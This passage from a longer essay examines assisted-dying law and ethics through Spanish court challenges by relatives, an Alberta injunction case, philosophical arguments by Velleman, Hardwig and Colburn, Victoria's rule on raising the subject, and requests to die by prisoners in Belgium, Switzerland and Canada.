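The rejected bill for England and Wales would have given relatives no right to appeal against a panel's approval. Spain also reviews every request before the death, but its higher courts have ruled that a close relative can sue to overturn an approval. In July 2024, Catalonia's review commission approved the request of Noelia Castillo, a young paraplegic woman. Her father went to court the day before she was due to die. Both courts that examined the evidence found that she met the legal criteria, but she had to wait another 601 days.

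### The request and the commission

Spain's law covers adults with a serious and incurable disease or a serious, chronic and disabling condition that causes constant and intolerable suffering. As on Canada's Track 2, the patient need not be close to death. She makes two written requests at least 15 days apart, and two doctors assess her. A doctor and a lawyer from the regional commission then have seven days to check the case and may interview her. The death can go ahead if they agree that she qualifies, and the full commission decides if they disagree.

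The most detailed account of Castillo's case is the trial court's judgment, *Sentencia nº 69/2025* (Juzgado de lo Contencioso Administrativo nº 12 de Barcelona, 2025). The authorities removed her from her parents' custody when she was a child. *Euthanasia case triggers row in Spain* (Gulf Daily News) reports that she spent much of her childhood in care homes and later described sexual assaults by an ex-boyfriend and by several men in a nightclub. In October 2022, she survived a suicide attempt that damaged her spinal cord. The injury left her with nerve pain and incontinence, and she used a wheelchair, though she could walk a little with support.

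During her rehabilitation in 2023, she told staff that she wanted an assisted death, and she and the staff agreed that she would wait until a year after the injury to apply. When she left the clinic, she had no home and nobody to take her in, so she moved into a residential hospital. An ethics committee met three times to discuss her capacity before she made her first formal request in April 2024.

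The commission's two reviewers thought that all 19 members should consider Castillo's case because she was so young and had a psychiatric history. The law sends a case to the full commission only if the reviewers disagree, so they agreed to record a disagreement they didn't have. The members then approved the request unanimously. The father's lawyers argued that the false disagreement made the approval void. Infobae's *El Supremo permite que los familiares cercanos recurran la eutanasia* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court found it had not changed the outcome or harmed his ability to argue his case. But a criminal investigation into the false disagreement was still open in January 2026, according to ACI Prensa's *La batalla legal de un padre para evitar la eutanasia*. The reviewers' attempt to give Castillo more protection had given her father a reason to sue. Legislators could avoid this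 by letting reviewers refer a difficult case openly.

### The note asking for a postponement

Four days before the planned date of 2 August 2024, the hospital received an email in the name of two of Castillo's friends. A note in her handwriting was attached. It said she was confused and asked for a six-month postponement. The medical director and a psychologist went to see her, and she told them she wanted to go ahead. The next day a notary visited and recorded the same answer.

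Castillo later testified that two young women from a religious community often came into her room uninvited. She said they woke her after a sleepless night and dictated the note, and she wrote it so that they would leave and let her sleep. The judge believed her, partly because hospital staff gave matching accounts.

The hospital was right to take the note seriously, since some people change their minds in the last few days, and it found out what had happened in about a day. A notary isn't trained to spot pressure, and an investigator from outside the hospital would have made the check more convincing, but a more thorough check need not have taken much longer. The father gave the note to the court as evidence that his daughter was wavering.

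### Court by court

A substitute judge suspended the planned death on 1 August, the day the father filed his claim. The suspension stayed in force while he appealed, even though he kept losing.

| Stage | Result | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona administrative court, to 14 March 2025 | The father cannot sue, and Castillo qualifies in any case | 225 |
| Catalonia's high court, to 19 September 2025 | The father can sue, but the approval stands | 189 |
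| Supreme Court, to 21 January 2026 | It refuses to hear his appeal | 124 |
| Constitutional Court and European Court of Human Rights, to the death on 26 March 2026 | Both refuse to stop the death | 64 |

The courts spent very little of this time on evidence. In the first stage, two courts took 77 days to decide which of them should hear the case. The trial judge, Irene Urbón, then heard the witnesses on 4 March 2025 and ruled ten days later.

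Urbón first had to decide whether the father had standing, the right to bring the case. Spain's law lets applicants challenge a refusal but does not mention challenges to an approval. In 2023, the Constitutional Court held that people with a "legitimate interest" could challenge an approval but did not define who they were. Urbón ruled that the father had no such interest. His daughter was an adult, he had brought no evidence that she lacked capacity, and she had not lived with her parents for years. Urbón did not doubt his affection for her but thought it was not enough to give him standing.

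She recognised that a higher court might disagree, so she ruled on the evidence too. Catalonia's high court gave the father standing, as Ara's *Noelia's euthanasia is postponed again* (2025) reports. Because she had already ruled on the evidence, the high court could uphold the approval in the same judgment without sending Castillo back for a trial.

The Supreme Court's order, Tribunal Supremo (2026), did not settle who can sue, because the father had already won that point and had no reason to appeal it. He mainly objected to how the lower courts had weighed the evidence, which the Supreme Court does not reconsider, according to El Día's *El Supremo rechaza el recurso* (2026). In February, the Constitutional Court found no violation of fundamental rights.

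The family then asked the European Court of Human Rights for interim measures, a temporary order to stop the death. The court refused in March, National Catholic Register's *Over Parents’ Objections, 25-Year-Old Woman Euthanized in Spain* reports. The refusal did not decide whether Spain had done enough to protect Castillo's life, the question the court had examined in *Mortier v. Belgium*, although some newspapers described it as a ruling in her favour.

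### The father's case and the daughter's reasons

The father argued that his daughter's mental illness made her unable to decide freely. She had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships and often suicidal thoughts, and she had tried to end her life several times before her injury. He believed her request was another symptom that treatment could change. He also presented videos of her walking with support as evidence that she was improving, and cited a 2023 report that her pain was under control.

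Castillo told the court that every day was horrible and painful, that the days seemed endless, and that the pain was getting worse. She had told a psychologist that she did not want to live like this and saw no meaning in her future. A psychiatrist who had seen her since November 2023 testified that she had never wavered and that her disorders did not affect her reasoning or will. Court-appointed forensic doctors agreed. The doctor who led her rehabilitation said she could already walk a little in 2023, her pain had increased since then, and her injury could not improve.

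The evidence on capacity strongly favored her. The father's lawyers claimed that many people saw her change her mind from day to day, but they called none of them as witnesses and produced no medical report that she lacked capacity. Such a report may have been hard to get, since an adult can refuse to be examined by her father's expert. But he had seven months to gather evidence, and the forensic doctors were independent of both sides.

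A better argument for the father's side was about whether her suffering could be relieved. According to the Catalan government's own summary, the rehabilitation doctor had written that Castillo's suffering came mainly from her psychiatric condition and that the injury made it worse. Her psychiatrist told the court that borderline personality disorder is a person's way of being and so cannot be cured. This seems too pessimistic. Mary Zanarini and colleagues followed 290 American patients with the disorder for ten years and reported in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in 2010 that 93 per cent had a remission lasting at least two years. Remission would not have restored feeling to Castillo's legs or ended her pain, and she might have wanted to die anyway. But a critic can accept that she had capacity and still ask whether a woman of 25 had been offered enough treatment.

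In July 2026, Castillo's mother complained to the United Nations that the Spanish state had failed in its duty to protect her daughter as a victim of gender-based violence. The complaint does not dispute how Spain applied the assisted-dying law, according to *La madre de Noelia Castillo presenta una queja a la ONU* (Vázquez, 2026). Castillo grew up partly in care, reported several assaults and had nowhere to live when she left the clinic, so it is easy to see why people think services failed her. Disability-rights critics would call this structural pressure, but the Spanish courts could decide only whether the approval was lawful. The mother's complaint came too late to help her daughter, but it might push the state to protect other women, and it does not delay anyone's request for assisted dying.

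A parent can sue out of love and still block a competent adult's choice. In this case, the relationship between father and daughter was not simply hostile. He visited her almost every day at one stage, and she had wanted him to know about her request. The minutes of a meeting of the right-to-die association Derecho a Morir Dignamente (2025) record that he drove her to the hearing and back, and that she had turned down a lawyer and chosen not to be a party to the case. In a television interview shortly before she died, quoted in Infobae's *Caso Noelia Castillo* (2026), she said she understood that a father does not want to lose a daughter, but that he had never respected her decision.

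### Francesc Augé and the Supreme Court's rule on standing

The Catalan commission approved another contested request the same month. Francesc Augé, a man in his fifties, had difficulty moving and speaking after several strokes and two heart attacks. He had asked that nobody tell his family about his request, but his father, a religious man in his nineties, sued in August 2024, and the courts suspended the assisted death.

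A different trial judge dismissed the father's claim that November solely because he lacked standing, without a hearing on the evidence. She wrote that Augé lived alone and was not close to his father, and that if every relative could sue, the right to an assisted death might become illusory. The father said that they had lived together in his house for many years. Prosecutors pointed to a forensic report that they said cast doubt on Augé's ability to make decisions. These claims may have been wrong, but they were specific enough to deserve a prompt answer.

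Catalonia's high court sent the case back in *Sentencia 1187/2025* (Tribunal Superior de Justicia de Cataluña, 2025). It reasoned that parents can have their own interest in a child staying alive, and that if nobody could challenge an approval, no court could correct a mistake before an irreversible act. If Augé's request was not truly free, a lawsuit would protect his liberty. The judges also answered the worry about delay: a lawsuit does not delay a death unless a judge separately decides to suspend it.

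That is legally correct but not very reassuring. If the judge does not suspend the procedure, the patient may die before the hearing, which would make the lawsuit pointless. Most judges who think a claim may have merit will therefore suspend the procedure. Relatives who can sue can usually get a delay too, unless the rules limit delays.

The Catalan government appealed to the Supreme Court. On 19 May 2026, the court ruled by 23 votes to 9 that people with a "particularly close" bond to the applicant can sue, and sent Augé's case back to the trial court, according to El Español's *El Supremo avala que un padre recurra la eutanasia autorizada* (2026). After almost two years, no court had held a trial on whether Augé had capacity. He and the government had understandably sought a dismissal, which would have ended the lawsuit at once, but a hearing like Castillo's might have let him proceed sooner.

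Sur in English's *Spanish Supreme Court rules parents can legally appeal against a child’s euthanasia* (2026) reports that the dissenting judges warned of an intolerable intrusion into personal autonomy. Público's *El Tribunal Supremo pide acortar los plazos de los procesos judiciales* (2026) reports that the majority recognised that delay adds to the applicant's suffering and asked for shorter deadlines.

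Augé still faced a hearing and two possible rounds of appeal. In August 2026 his father, by then 96 and ill, decided to drop the lawsuit, according to Infobae's *Francesc Augé podrá tener una muerte digna* (2026), but he did not file the withdrawal until 1 October. In between, Augé attempted suicide and was hospitalized. The court closed the case later in October, more than two years after the approval, as laSexta's *La Justicia da vía libre a la eutanasia de un hombre* reports. Nobody can say how far the wait contributed to the attempt, but the risk that it did is a reason not to treat a suspension as a harmless precaution.

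### A father's challenge in Alberta

A Canadian judge dealt with a similar conflict in *WV v. MV* (2024). MV, a 27-year-old woman who lived with her father in Calgary, was approved for an assisted death after two assessors disagreed about whether she qualified and a third found that she did. Her father, WV, said that she was physically healthy, had autism and ADHD, and that any physical symptoms had a psychological cause. He obtained a temporary injunction the day before her planned death at the start of February.

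Canada has no commission that approves a death beforehand, so the court had no official approval to overturn. Justice Colin Feasby of the Court of King's Bench held that he could not second-guess the assessors' clinical judgement, but he thought there was a serious question about how the health authority had handled the assessments. He then weighed the harm on each side, as judges do when someone asks for an injunction. The father stood to lose his daughter, but an injunction would leave her to choose between a life she found intolerable and trying to end it without medical help. In March, Feasby decided that her autonomy and dignity outweighed her father's loss.

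MV had not told the court what her condition was or why she wanted to die, and Feasby did not make her. Unlike Castillo, she therefore did not have to defend her reasons to a judge and her father. It also meant that no one tested the father's account of her health, which is somewhat uncomfortable given that the first two assessors had disagreed. Feasby lifted the injunction but put his decision on hold for 30 days so that the father could appeal. The father appealed, and MV had to keep waiting until he dropped the appeal in June.

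The Alberta court reached its first decision in under two months, while the Barcelona court took more than seven. In both cases, the person seeking to die won that decision but still had to wait.

### Reporting coercion without a veto

An outsider sometimes knows something that the assessors missed. A neighbour might have heard a son threaten his father, or a carer might have seen the son coach his father on what to tell the doctor. A good procedure would get this information to someone who can act on it, without letting the neighbour or carer delay the death for as long as they can afford a lawyer.

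Rules about who can sue do this badly. In the Augé case, Spain's prosecutors proposed letting relatives sue only if they had an intense emotional bond with the applicant at the time and no conflict of interest, and barring associations from suing. This would exclude an estranged brother who wants to make a point. But the neighbour and the carer might also fail the test, while a son who lives with his father and bullies him might pass. Barring associations also achieves little if they can pay for a relative's case. Abogados Cristianos, a conservative Catholic legal group, represented Castillo's father throughout.

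It would be better to let anyone report coercion but give very few people the power to stop a death. A report would have to describe what the person saw or heard. An investigator from outside the commission would see the patient alone within a day or two, and could talk to the carers or arrange a safe place to stay. Public prosecutors could take a serious case to court, since Spain's Constitutional Court has suggested that they may challenge approvals. A neighbour could report coercion without needing any money, but could not appeal.

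Some relatives will still want a judge to hear them, particularly if they distrust the investigator. Several rules would keep their lawsuits from becoming a veto:

- The judge would decide standing and substance together, as Urbón did, so that a reversal on standing would not restart the case.
- A suspension would need specific evidence of coercion or incapacity, and would expire after perhaps 14 days unless a judge found that the evidence held up.
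- If the relative lost, the suspension would end within a few days unless an appeal court saw a real prospect of success and renewed it.

If the suspension had ended with Urbón's judgment, Castillo would have waited about a year less. Spanish courts can work fast, since they settle disputes over who may stand in an election within days.

A rushed court may make more mistakes, and a mistaken approval is irreversible. Psychiatric evidence takes time to prepare, and a frightened patient may need several conversations before he admits that he is being threatened. But a long lawsuit gives him more time but not necessarily anyone to talk to. Suppose, hypothetically, that relatives challenge 20 approvals and two of the patients are being threatened. The other 18 would wait a combined total of almost 30 years at the pace of Castillo's case, or about eight months with a 14-day check. The longer procedure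 is worth considering only if it finds threats that two weeks of proper investigation would miss, and little of Castillo's 601 days was spent looking for any.

For a patient with a week to live, even a 14-day wait would amount to a refusal, so a judge would have to see them within a day or two. Such patients are common. ACI Prensa reports 924 requests in Spain in 2024, and 308 of the applicants died before they could finish the procedure.

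Lawsuits by relatives remain rare. Catalonia's commission approved 445 requests between 2021 and 2024, according to El Periódico's *El Supremo fija criterio* (2026), and the cases of Castillo and Augé were the first of their kind. The Supreme Court's rule may still affect applicants whose relatives never sue. An applicant who knows a parent could delay the death for two years has good reason to keep the request secret, as Augé tried to do. The family then loses the chance to say goodbye, and a sister who knows about a threat may not find out about the request in time to report the threat.

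## Whether the offer of death is itself a pressure

Assessors in Oregon, Canada and Spain look for a threatening relative, a missing service or an illness that has distorted a request. The philosopher David Velleman argues in *Against the Right to Die* (1992) that a right to assisted dying can harm patients even when none of these is present, because once they have the option, they can no longer be alive without having to explain why. He believes that some people are morally entitled to help in dying, and that a doctor may be the right person to give it. He objects to a rule that gives the patient the choice, though he says he is far from a final judgement even on that.

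### How an extra option can harm

In bargaining, a new option can hurt even someone who chooses well and is free to ignore it, as the economist Thomas Schelling showed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes a binding bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up the option to pay more. Because "freedom may be freedom to capitulate", a negotiator who remains free to concede is in a weaker position.

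The philosopher Gerald Dworkin found similar cases outside bargaining in his 1982 paper *Is More Choice Better than Less?* Velleman borrows one about a night cashier who is safer if he cannot open the shop's safe, because being able to open it makes him worth robbing. If a robber points a gun at him, he will open it and be right to, but he can consistently wish that he had never been able to.

Unlike the cashier, a patient may have no enemy who profits from her option, so another of Dworkin's examples fits her better. In that example, which Pomona College course notes discuss, parents can test for Down's syndrome and legally end a pregnancy. Having a child with the condition then becomes more of a choice, and other people may hold the parents responsible for it. Stith (2011) compares a woman who lost part of an organ to cancer surgery with another who freely sold hers. Their health is equally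 limited, but friends and family will partly blame the seller and may support her less.

### Alive by default

Velleman assumes that patients never make mistakes and ask for death only when it is best for them. This sets aside the usual worries about depression and decision-making capacity, so any remaining harm must come from having the option to die.

People ordinarily treat a sick man's existence as a given that he has to cope with but not justify. Once he has the option of an assisted death, he can go on living only by declining it. Velleman compares this to a dinner invitation. Before you are invited, you are absent by default, but afterwards you can stay away only by refusing, which may be worse than going.

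People also hold one another responsible for their choices and ask for reasons. If the man's family and friends see him as choosing to live, they may expect him to justify it. Symons and Chua (2019) put the argument this way in *'Alive by default'*, saying that he has to justify his choice if his peers are to see him as reasonable. Velleman thinks this matters especially to people who are ill, because illness may have left them with little to enjoy except other people's company. If the man's family and friends find his reasons for living weak, they may stop treating him as someone worth reasoning with, and he would lose the company that made his life worth living.

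He is also likely to find it hard to justify staying alive. Velleman describes his culture as extremely hostile to passive and dependent lives, and the people the man must convince are often the ones who pay for his care or provide it. The subject is so awkward that he has to guess what they think, and even if they say nothing, he can reasonably guess that they have noticed the advantages of his death. He may rationally decide that dying is better than living on those terms, though not having the option would have been better for him than either. Velleman compares him to a man in a culture obsessed with honour, who has good reason to accept a duel because he would lose his standing by refusing, but who could keep it without fighting if duels were impossible.

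A loving family could try to reassure the man, but he may not be able to believe them. Silva (2016), in *Euthanasia*, models this as "cheap talk", in which the family can say anything without penalty and the patient cannot check whether it is true. Let *y* be how much the family wants him to live, which only they know and which is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. They want him to live if *y* is at least 0, while he wants to live if it is at least −¼, because he also cares about his own life.

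The patient has only two choices, so the family's message matters only if it decides between them. They will therefore encourage him to live when *y* is above 0 and to die when it is below. He knows this, and still does best on average by following them. But when *y* lies between −¼ and 0, which happens one time in eight, he dies although he would have chosen to live had he known how mild their wish was. In the other possible outcome, he ignores what they say and decides without knowing how they feel.

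Where assisted dying is illegal, the same patient lives in three cases out of eight when he would have preferred to die, so in this model legalisation benefits him on average. Silva still counts the result against legalisation, because the patient does exactly what his family would have decided for him, and few people would give families that power. If we judge only by errors, a ban is better only if an unwanted death is more than three times as bad as an unwanted survival, which many people would accept. The model's weak point is that real families can do more than talk. A daughter who changes her job to look after her father gives him evidence of her willingness to care for him that is hard to fake.

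### A good choice that leaves her worse off

Suppose a seriously ill woman's life is worth 10 to her if nobody expects her to defend it and 6 if she has to defend it to others, while an assisted death is worth 7. Once she is offered an assisted death, she has to defend staying alive, so her options are now worth 6 and 7, and she freely asks to die. She has chosen correctly, but the offer has left her 3 worse off than she was before it.

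No test of capacity or coercion would detect this. She has capacity, and her answer is the same on day 90 as on day 1, because 7 is still more than 6. If a doctor sees her alone and asks whether anyone has threatened or pressured her, she can truthfully say no. On a panel where any single member can veto, no member would have grounds to do so.

An assessor could ask whether she wishes nobody had offered, and she might say yes. But refusing her at that point would probably not bring back the 10, since her family would know she had wanted to go. Asking her in advance whether she would like the offer doesn't help either because, as Velleman points out, asking someone whether she wants an invitation usually puts her in the same awkward position as inviting her.

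If her family convinced her that they wanted no explanation, and the value of defended life rose from 6 to 8, she would choose to live. Better home care might have the same effect, because she would have less to apologise for.

Velleman's argument depends heavily on how much the offer of death lowers the value of a person's life, and nobody has measured this. Oregon's figures on patients who worried about being a burden can't show it, because those patients might have felt the same without the law. Researchers could ask seriously ill people, before and after a law takes effect, whether anyone expects them to explain why they are still alive. If hardly anyone reported this, the argument would be much weaker.

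### Hardwig's duty to die

In *Is There a Duty to Die?* (*Hastings Center Report*, 1997), the American philosopher John Hardwig describes an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who was terrified of death and kept choosing aggressive treatment. She lived for nearly two more years, and her 55-year-old daughter, her only remaining family, lost her savings, home, job and career caring for her. Hardwig argues that a person can have a duty to die when living on would take this much from the people she loves, even if she would prefer to live. He thinks the duty becomes stronger with age.

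Velleman and Hardwig agree that families bear real burdens and that patients know it. Velleman thinks this makes the option of death dangerous. Hardwig argues that a patient who ignores these burdens treats her family as if their lives didn't matter, and his example makes this argument hard to dismiss.

But the daughter lost so much because nobody else paid for the care. With a publicly funded carer, the mother could have had her two years and the daughter could have kept her house. Hardwig accepted that a duty to die would be rare in a society that provided properly for chronically ill people, so the duty he describes comes largely from structural pressure. It also seems to assume that the daughter has an unlimited duty of care, which only her mother's death can end. It would be more natural to limit the daughter's duty first and let her say that she could not give up her job.

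If people widely believed in such a duty, ill people who wanted to live would have even more to justify. An assessor would also find it harder to recognise pressure, because a son who told his father it was time to die could sincerely believe he was giving moral advice.

### Replies from supporters of the option

Patients can already refuse treatment, so someone on dialysis, who can stop, is in a sense also alive by choice. The bioethicist Dan Brock raised cases of this kind against Velleman, and the revised version of *Against the Right to Die* concedes that the option to refuse treatment may be just as harmful for some patients. Velleman says society must tolerate this harm because treating people against their will is assault. He adds that if he believed people had a moral right to end their lives, he would not consider arguments that protecting that right has harmful consequences.

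In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, David Velleman rejects the idea that a person has a right to end his life simply because he would be better off dead. His argument can only persuade people who already doubt that there is such a right. Frances Kamm defends a right to choose death. Doctors may give a dying patient pain relief that they expect to shorten her life, and Kamm argues that they may sometimes also act to cause death, when death is the lesser evil. Her opponents reply that intending an evil is much worse than foreseeing it.

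The concession about refusing treatment also suggests a way to test Velleman's argument. People on long-term dialysis have had the option of stopping for decades. If he is right, they should often feel that they have to justify carrying on, and researchers could ask them whether they do.

Another reply is that taking the option away harms the people who need it. In his Tanner Lectures, the American judge Richard Posner concentrated on severely ill patients who, without help, could not end their lives or could do so only with great pain or fear. He also argued that people who can count on legal help later have less reason to end their lives early, while they still can. The table lists some of the people on each side, using invented values.

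| | Life before the offer | Life after the offer | Death | Her choice | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who feels she must justify living | 10 | 6 | 7 | Death | −3 |
| A woman who feels this slightly | 10 | 9 | 7 | Life | −1 |
| A woman who is suffering badly | 2 | 1 | 7 | Death | +5 |
| A woman who finds the option a comfort | 8 | 9 | 7 | Life | +1 |

If 100 ill people included three like the first woman, 30 like the second and ten like the third, and the offer made no difference to the rest, the offer would do more good than harm, by 50 to 39. With 60 like the second woman instead of 30, it would do more harm than good, by 69 to 50. In both cases, most of the harm falls on people like the second woman, who stay alive and never ask for anything, so records of assisted deaths would not include them.

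In *Autonomy, voluntariness and assisted dying* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2020), the philosopher Ben Colburn defends legalising assisted dying for the sake of people who do not want to die. He argues that a person does not act voluntarily if she acts only because she has no acceptable alternative. A dying man may go into a hospice because the only alternative he can see is a lonely suicide. If he could have an assisted death that he found acceptable, and still preferred the hospice, he would be there voluntarily. Velleman thinks that having to choose life is a loss, but on Colburn's account this man benefits from it.

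Some evidence from Australia supports Colburn. Andrew Denton (2026), who founded the assisted-dying campaign group Go Gentle, told the National Press Club that about a third of Australians who complete the approval process never have an assisted death. Some lose capacity, but he said that for most of them, knowing they have the choice is enough. However, these people all sought the option, and Velleman worries about people who would never have asked for it.

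Colburn considers the objection that assisted-dying laws show disrespect for disabled people in the same 2022 paper in which he criticised opponents for claiming harm to disabled people without data. He concludes that the objection does not justify a general ban. His conclusion is persuasive for laws that cover only dying people, but less so for Canada's Track 2, because of the double standard critics see there. Velleman notes that offering a student remedial lessons implies that she is falling behind, and a disabled person could reasonably read an offer of death in a similar way.

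Velleman would let doctors help patients to die but never require them to, and he sometimes thinks that the best policy is "no policy at all". Doctors would then help quietly, and the authorities would not enforce the rules against it. This might keep most people alive by default, but the paralysed woman would have to find a sympathetic doctor. There would also be no second assessor and no record for a committee to read, so a son who pushed his father into asking would be less likely to be caught than under any of the laws described so far.

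### Victoria's ban on raising the subject

A legislature can instead keep the option and stop doctors from offering it. Victoria's 2017 act has a ban like New Zealand's. Health practitioners may answer a patient who asks about assisted dying, but they may not bring it up. This addresses the part of Velleman's worry about what an offer implies, since a patient whose doctor suggests assisted dying may conclude that she has given up on him. The ban can't make staying alive the default again, because plenty of Victorians know that a dying person can ask for assisted dying.

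The Canadian providers' worry about patients who don't know they can ask applies here too. Lindy Willmott and colleagues interviewed 32 Victorian doctors who took part in assisted dying, and the ban was one of the doctors' main complaints about the law (*Medical Journal of Australia*, 2021). Relatives of people who had sought an assisted death also described the ban as a barrier, in interviews that Ben White and colleagues published in the same journal in 2023. This is fairly good evidence that the ban kept some patients uninformed or made them lose time, but those families did eventually find out about the option, and nobody has counted the patients who never did.

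Assisted deaths in Victoria rose from 0.3 per cent of all deaths in 2019–20 to 1.1 per cent, according to Christian Today's *400% increase in euthanasia deaths in Australian state of Victoria*. Victoria banned doctors from raising the subject throughout this period, so many patients were learning about the option some other way. Denton puts the national share at 2 per cent, and most other Australian states let doctors raise the subject. The ban may explain part of Victoria's lower share, but the state has also been stricter in other ways.

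Hospital + Healthcare's *Victoria accepts voluntary assisted dying recommendations* reports that the state government agreed to change the rule against health practitioners raising assisted dying with patients, after hearing that it prevented important conversations. Parliament passed the change on 18 November 2025. The Victorian Department of Health's *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying* says that from 19 April 2027, doctors, nurses, psychologists and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health practitioners may raise assisted dying when discussing end-of-life care options. The patient should then hear about it alongside other care.

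In her speech to the state parliament, *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025*, Kat Theophanous supported assisted dying but worried about how many kinds of practitioner could raise it, given how much their experience and workplaces differ. The campaign group Right To Life UK considers that letting practitioners raise the subject removes a safeguard. Elsewhere in Australia, the Northern Territory government's 2026 bill barred doctors from doing so, according to Do Rzeczy's *Australia legalizuje "wspomagane samobójstwo"*.

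Victoria could have informed patients about assisted dying without asking doctors to single anyone out. Hospitals could give everyone with a terminal diagnosis the same booklet, listing assisted dying alongside hospice care, home nursing and the right to refuse treatment. A patient would have no reason to take it as a judgement on his own life. Velleman could fairly object that every dying patient would have to decline the option, including people who would have preferred never to think about it. Even so, the booklet seems better than a ban on doctors raising the subject, which leaves patients uninformed if they don't already know about the option.

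### If people stopped ageing

Velleman's patient has to justify months or years of life, but the British bioethicist John Harris considered people who might live for centuries. In *Intimations of Immortality*, a 2000 essay in *Science*, he argued that if medicine greatly slowed or stopped ageing, societies would struggle to make room for new generations. They might have to decide collectively on a reasonable length of life and ensure that people who reached it died, by suicide, euthanasia or having their ageing switched back on. He called this "generational cleansing". He did not present it as attractive, but he doubted that anyone had a coherent ethical case for preventing longer lives.

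A town that keeps its population at one million has room for 12,500 births a year if people live to 80 on average, but only 1,000 births a year if they live to 1,000 years. Everyone who stays alive takes a place that a child could have had, however healthy, rich and independent they are. A woman of 400 might have no illness or care bill to feel guilty about, but her neighbours could still ask her every year why she had not chosen to die.

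Harris's essay describes open compulsion, but Velleman's argument suggests that a town could get much the same result without forcing anyone. It would only have to make exit easy and respectable, and tell people how many couples were waiting to have a child. Everyone who chose to die would pass a test of capacity and voluntariness.

The town could reduce the pressure by choosing how it allocates births. If a family could have a baby only when one of its own members died, a great-grandmother would know which relatives were waiting to have a child, and her descendants would have the same interest in her death as heirs have now. If the town pooled the places and drew lots, no family would gain noticeably from a particular death. Some general pressure would remain, and fewer children would be born than if old people were pressured to die. Ethicists disagree about whether that is a loss to anyone,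 but a child who is never conceived does not have to live with the result, while the woman of 400 would give up a life she already has and wants to keep.

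## Prisoners who ask to die

Custody is the closest existing case to an upload's dependence on its host. A man serving an indefinite sentence cannot change his doctor, move somewhere quieter or ask a neighbour to look in on him. The prison decides who treats him and who visits, and if he asks for an assisted death, its staff decide whether an outside assessor hears about it. Hardly any patient living at home depends on one institution for so much.

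A prison can give a prisoner a reason to want to die and then have its own doctor judge the request. A callous governor could neglect prisoners who are expensive to keep and approve their requests, while a governor who feared bad publicity could refuse everyone. Whoever controls a person's living conditions should therefore not judge that person's request to die. Courts, parole boards and inspectors can provide some independence, but their record is mixed.

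### Frank Van den Bleeken

Frank Van den Bleeken raped and killed a 19-year-old woman in Belgium, and attacked three other people within weeks of his release seven years later. A court found him not responsible for his acts because of his mental state. He should have received psychiatric treatment, but the authorities held him in an ordinary prison without it, according to VRT NWS's *Euthanasia not for solving society's failings*. In 2011 he asked for an assisted death because of unbearable psychological suffering. He did not want to be freed because he thought he would hurt someone again. He saw two options, a specialised institution in the Netherlands or death, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Euthanasia of detainee*.

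Three psychiatrists supported his request. Belgium's federal euthanasia commission, which normally reads files after a death, held that doctors had to exhaust every treatment first. Van den Bleeken sued the justice minister in 2013, asking for either the transfer to the Netherlands or an assisted death. In September 2014 a Brussels appeal court ruled that the minister had no power to order the transfer, and the two sides agreed that he would go to a hospital for 48 hours to die, according to De Standaard's *Al vier jaar vraagt Frank Van den Bleeken verlost te worden*. The state had not yet arranged treatment for him when it made this agreement.

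No hospital would take Frank Van den Bleeken, so his euthanasia was scheduled for 11 January 2015 in Bruges prison. It was called off days beforehand, and he went to a newly opened forensic psychiatric centre in Ghent for assessment. VRT NWS's *No euthanasia for Bruges jail inmate after all* reports that the new justice minister, Koen Geens, intervened personally and that the doctor withdrew. The ministry said the decision was the doctors' and that medical confidentiality prevented them from explaining it, according to The Independent's *Belgian rapist and murderer Frank Van den Bleeken denied request to die*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the minister influenced the decision. His intervention probably protected a man who needed treatment, but the same kind of intervention could also block someone whose wish to die was settled.

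*Assisted death for prisoners and forensic patients*, by the forensic psychiatrists Jones and Simpson (2024), reports that he made no further requests after the transfer and concludes that his suffering does not seem to have been beyond relief. The lack of further requests from one man is weak evidence, and he may have stopped asking because he expected another refusal. But he had complained for years that nobody was treating him, so the conclusion is probably right.

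CTV News' *The number of medically-assisted deaths in Canada's prisons a concern* describes a 2015 study of 17 other Belgian prisoners, all long-term, who requested an assisted death because of the suffering that detention caused them. None of the requests succeeded. Some of these refusals may well have been right, but refusing a request does not change the detention that led to it.

Peter Vogt's case in Switzerland is harder. He received a ten-year sentence for rape in 1996, and a later law let the authorities hold him indefinitely. He applied for assisted suicide in 2018, citing kidney disease, heart disease and mental suffering, and compared his confinement to being buried alive. The authorities decided that prisoners could have assisted suicide under certain conditions, and he died in February 2023. Jones and Simpson find it at least ironic that a state can deliberately make someone's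 life worse and then accept the resulting suffering as grounds for an assisted death. A supporter can answer that if Vogt really was too dangerous to release, making him live out his confinement would have added to a punishment he had already served. This answer is strong only if the authorities had seriously tried to make his confinement bearable.

Some prisoners want to die for reasons other than custody. Geneviève Lhermitte killed her five children in Belgium in 2007 and later received a life sentence. She was released in 2019 on condition that she had psychiatric treatment, and she died by euthanasia in 2023. Her mother said that Lhermitte's suffering came from losing her children, a loss that no change in her living conditions could have undone.

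### Canada's federal prisoners

Canada lets prisoners apply for an assisted death under the same criteria as everyone else. The Office of the Correctional Investigator, the ombudsman for federal prisoners, examined two such deaths in its *Annual Report 2019-2020* (2020).

The first man was terminally ill, had no record of violence, and was serving two years, the shortest sentence that leads to a federal prison. Within weeks of learning his prognosis, he expressed interest in compassionate parole. The Parole Board refused to release him, and he was still trying to appeal a few weeks before his assisted death inside the prison. Ivan Zinger, then the Correctional Investigator, accepted that the clinicians had carried out the procedure properly, but argued that the man "chose" it only because the authorities had denied or failed to consider every other option.

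The prison service replied that the man had explicitly asked for an assisted death and that clinicians should respect the wishes of competent patients. But Zinger had not disputed his competence. The late appeal is good evidence that the man would rather have left prison. He might still have wanted an assisted death at home, and the Parole Board could have found out by releasing him.

In the second case, a terminally ill man who was also mentally ill and suicidal threatened to kill himself if he could not have an assisted death. He had very little prospect of release because Canada had designated him a Dangerous Offender, a status that allows indefinite detention. His threats could have come from his mental illness or from a strong wish to escape his physical illness. Zinger questioned whether anyone could separate either cause from the hopelessness of being locked up.

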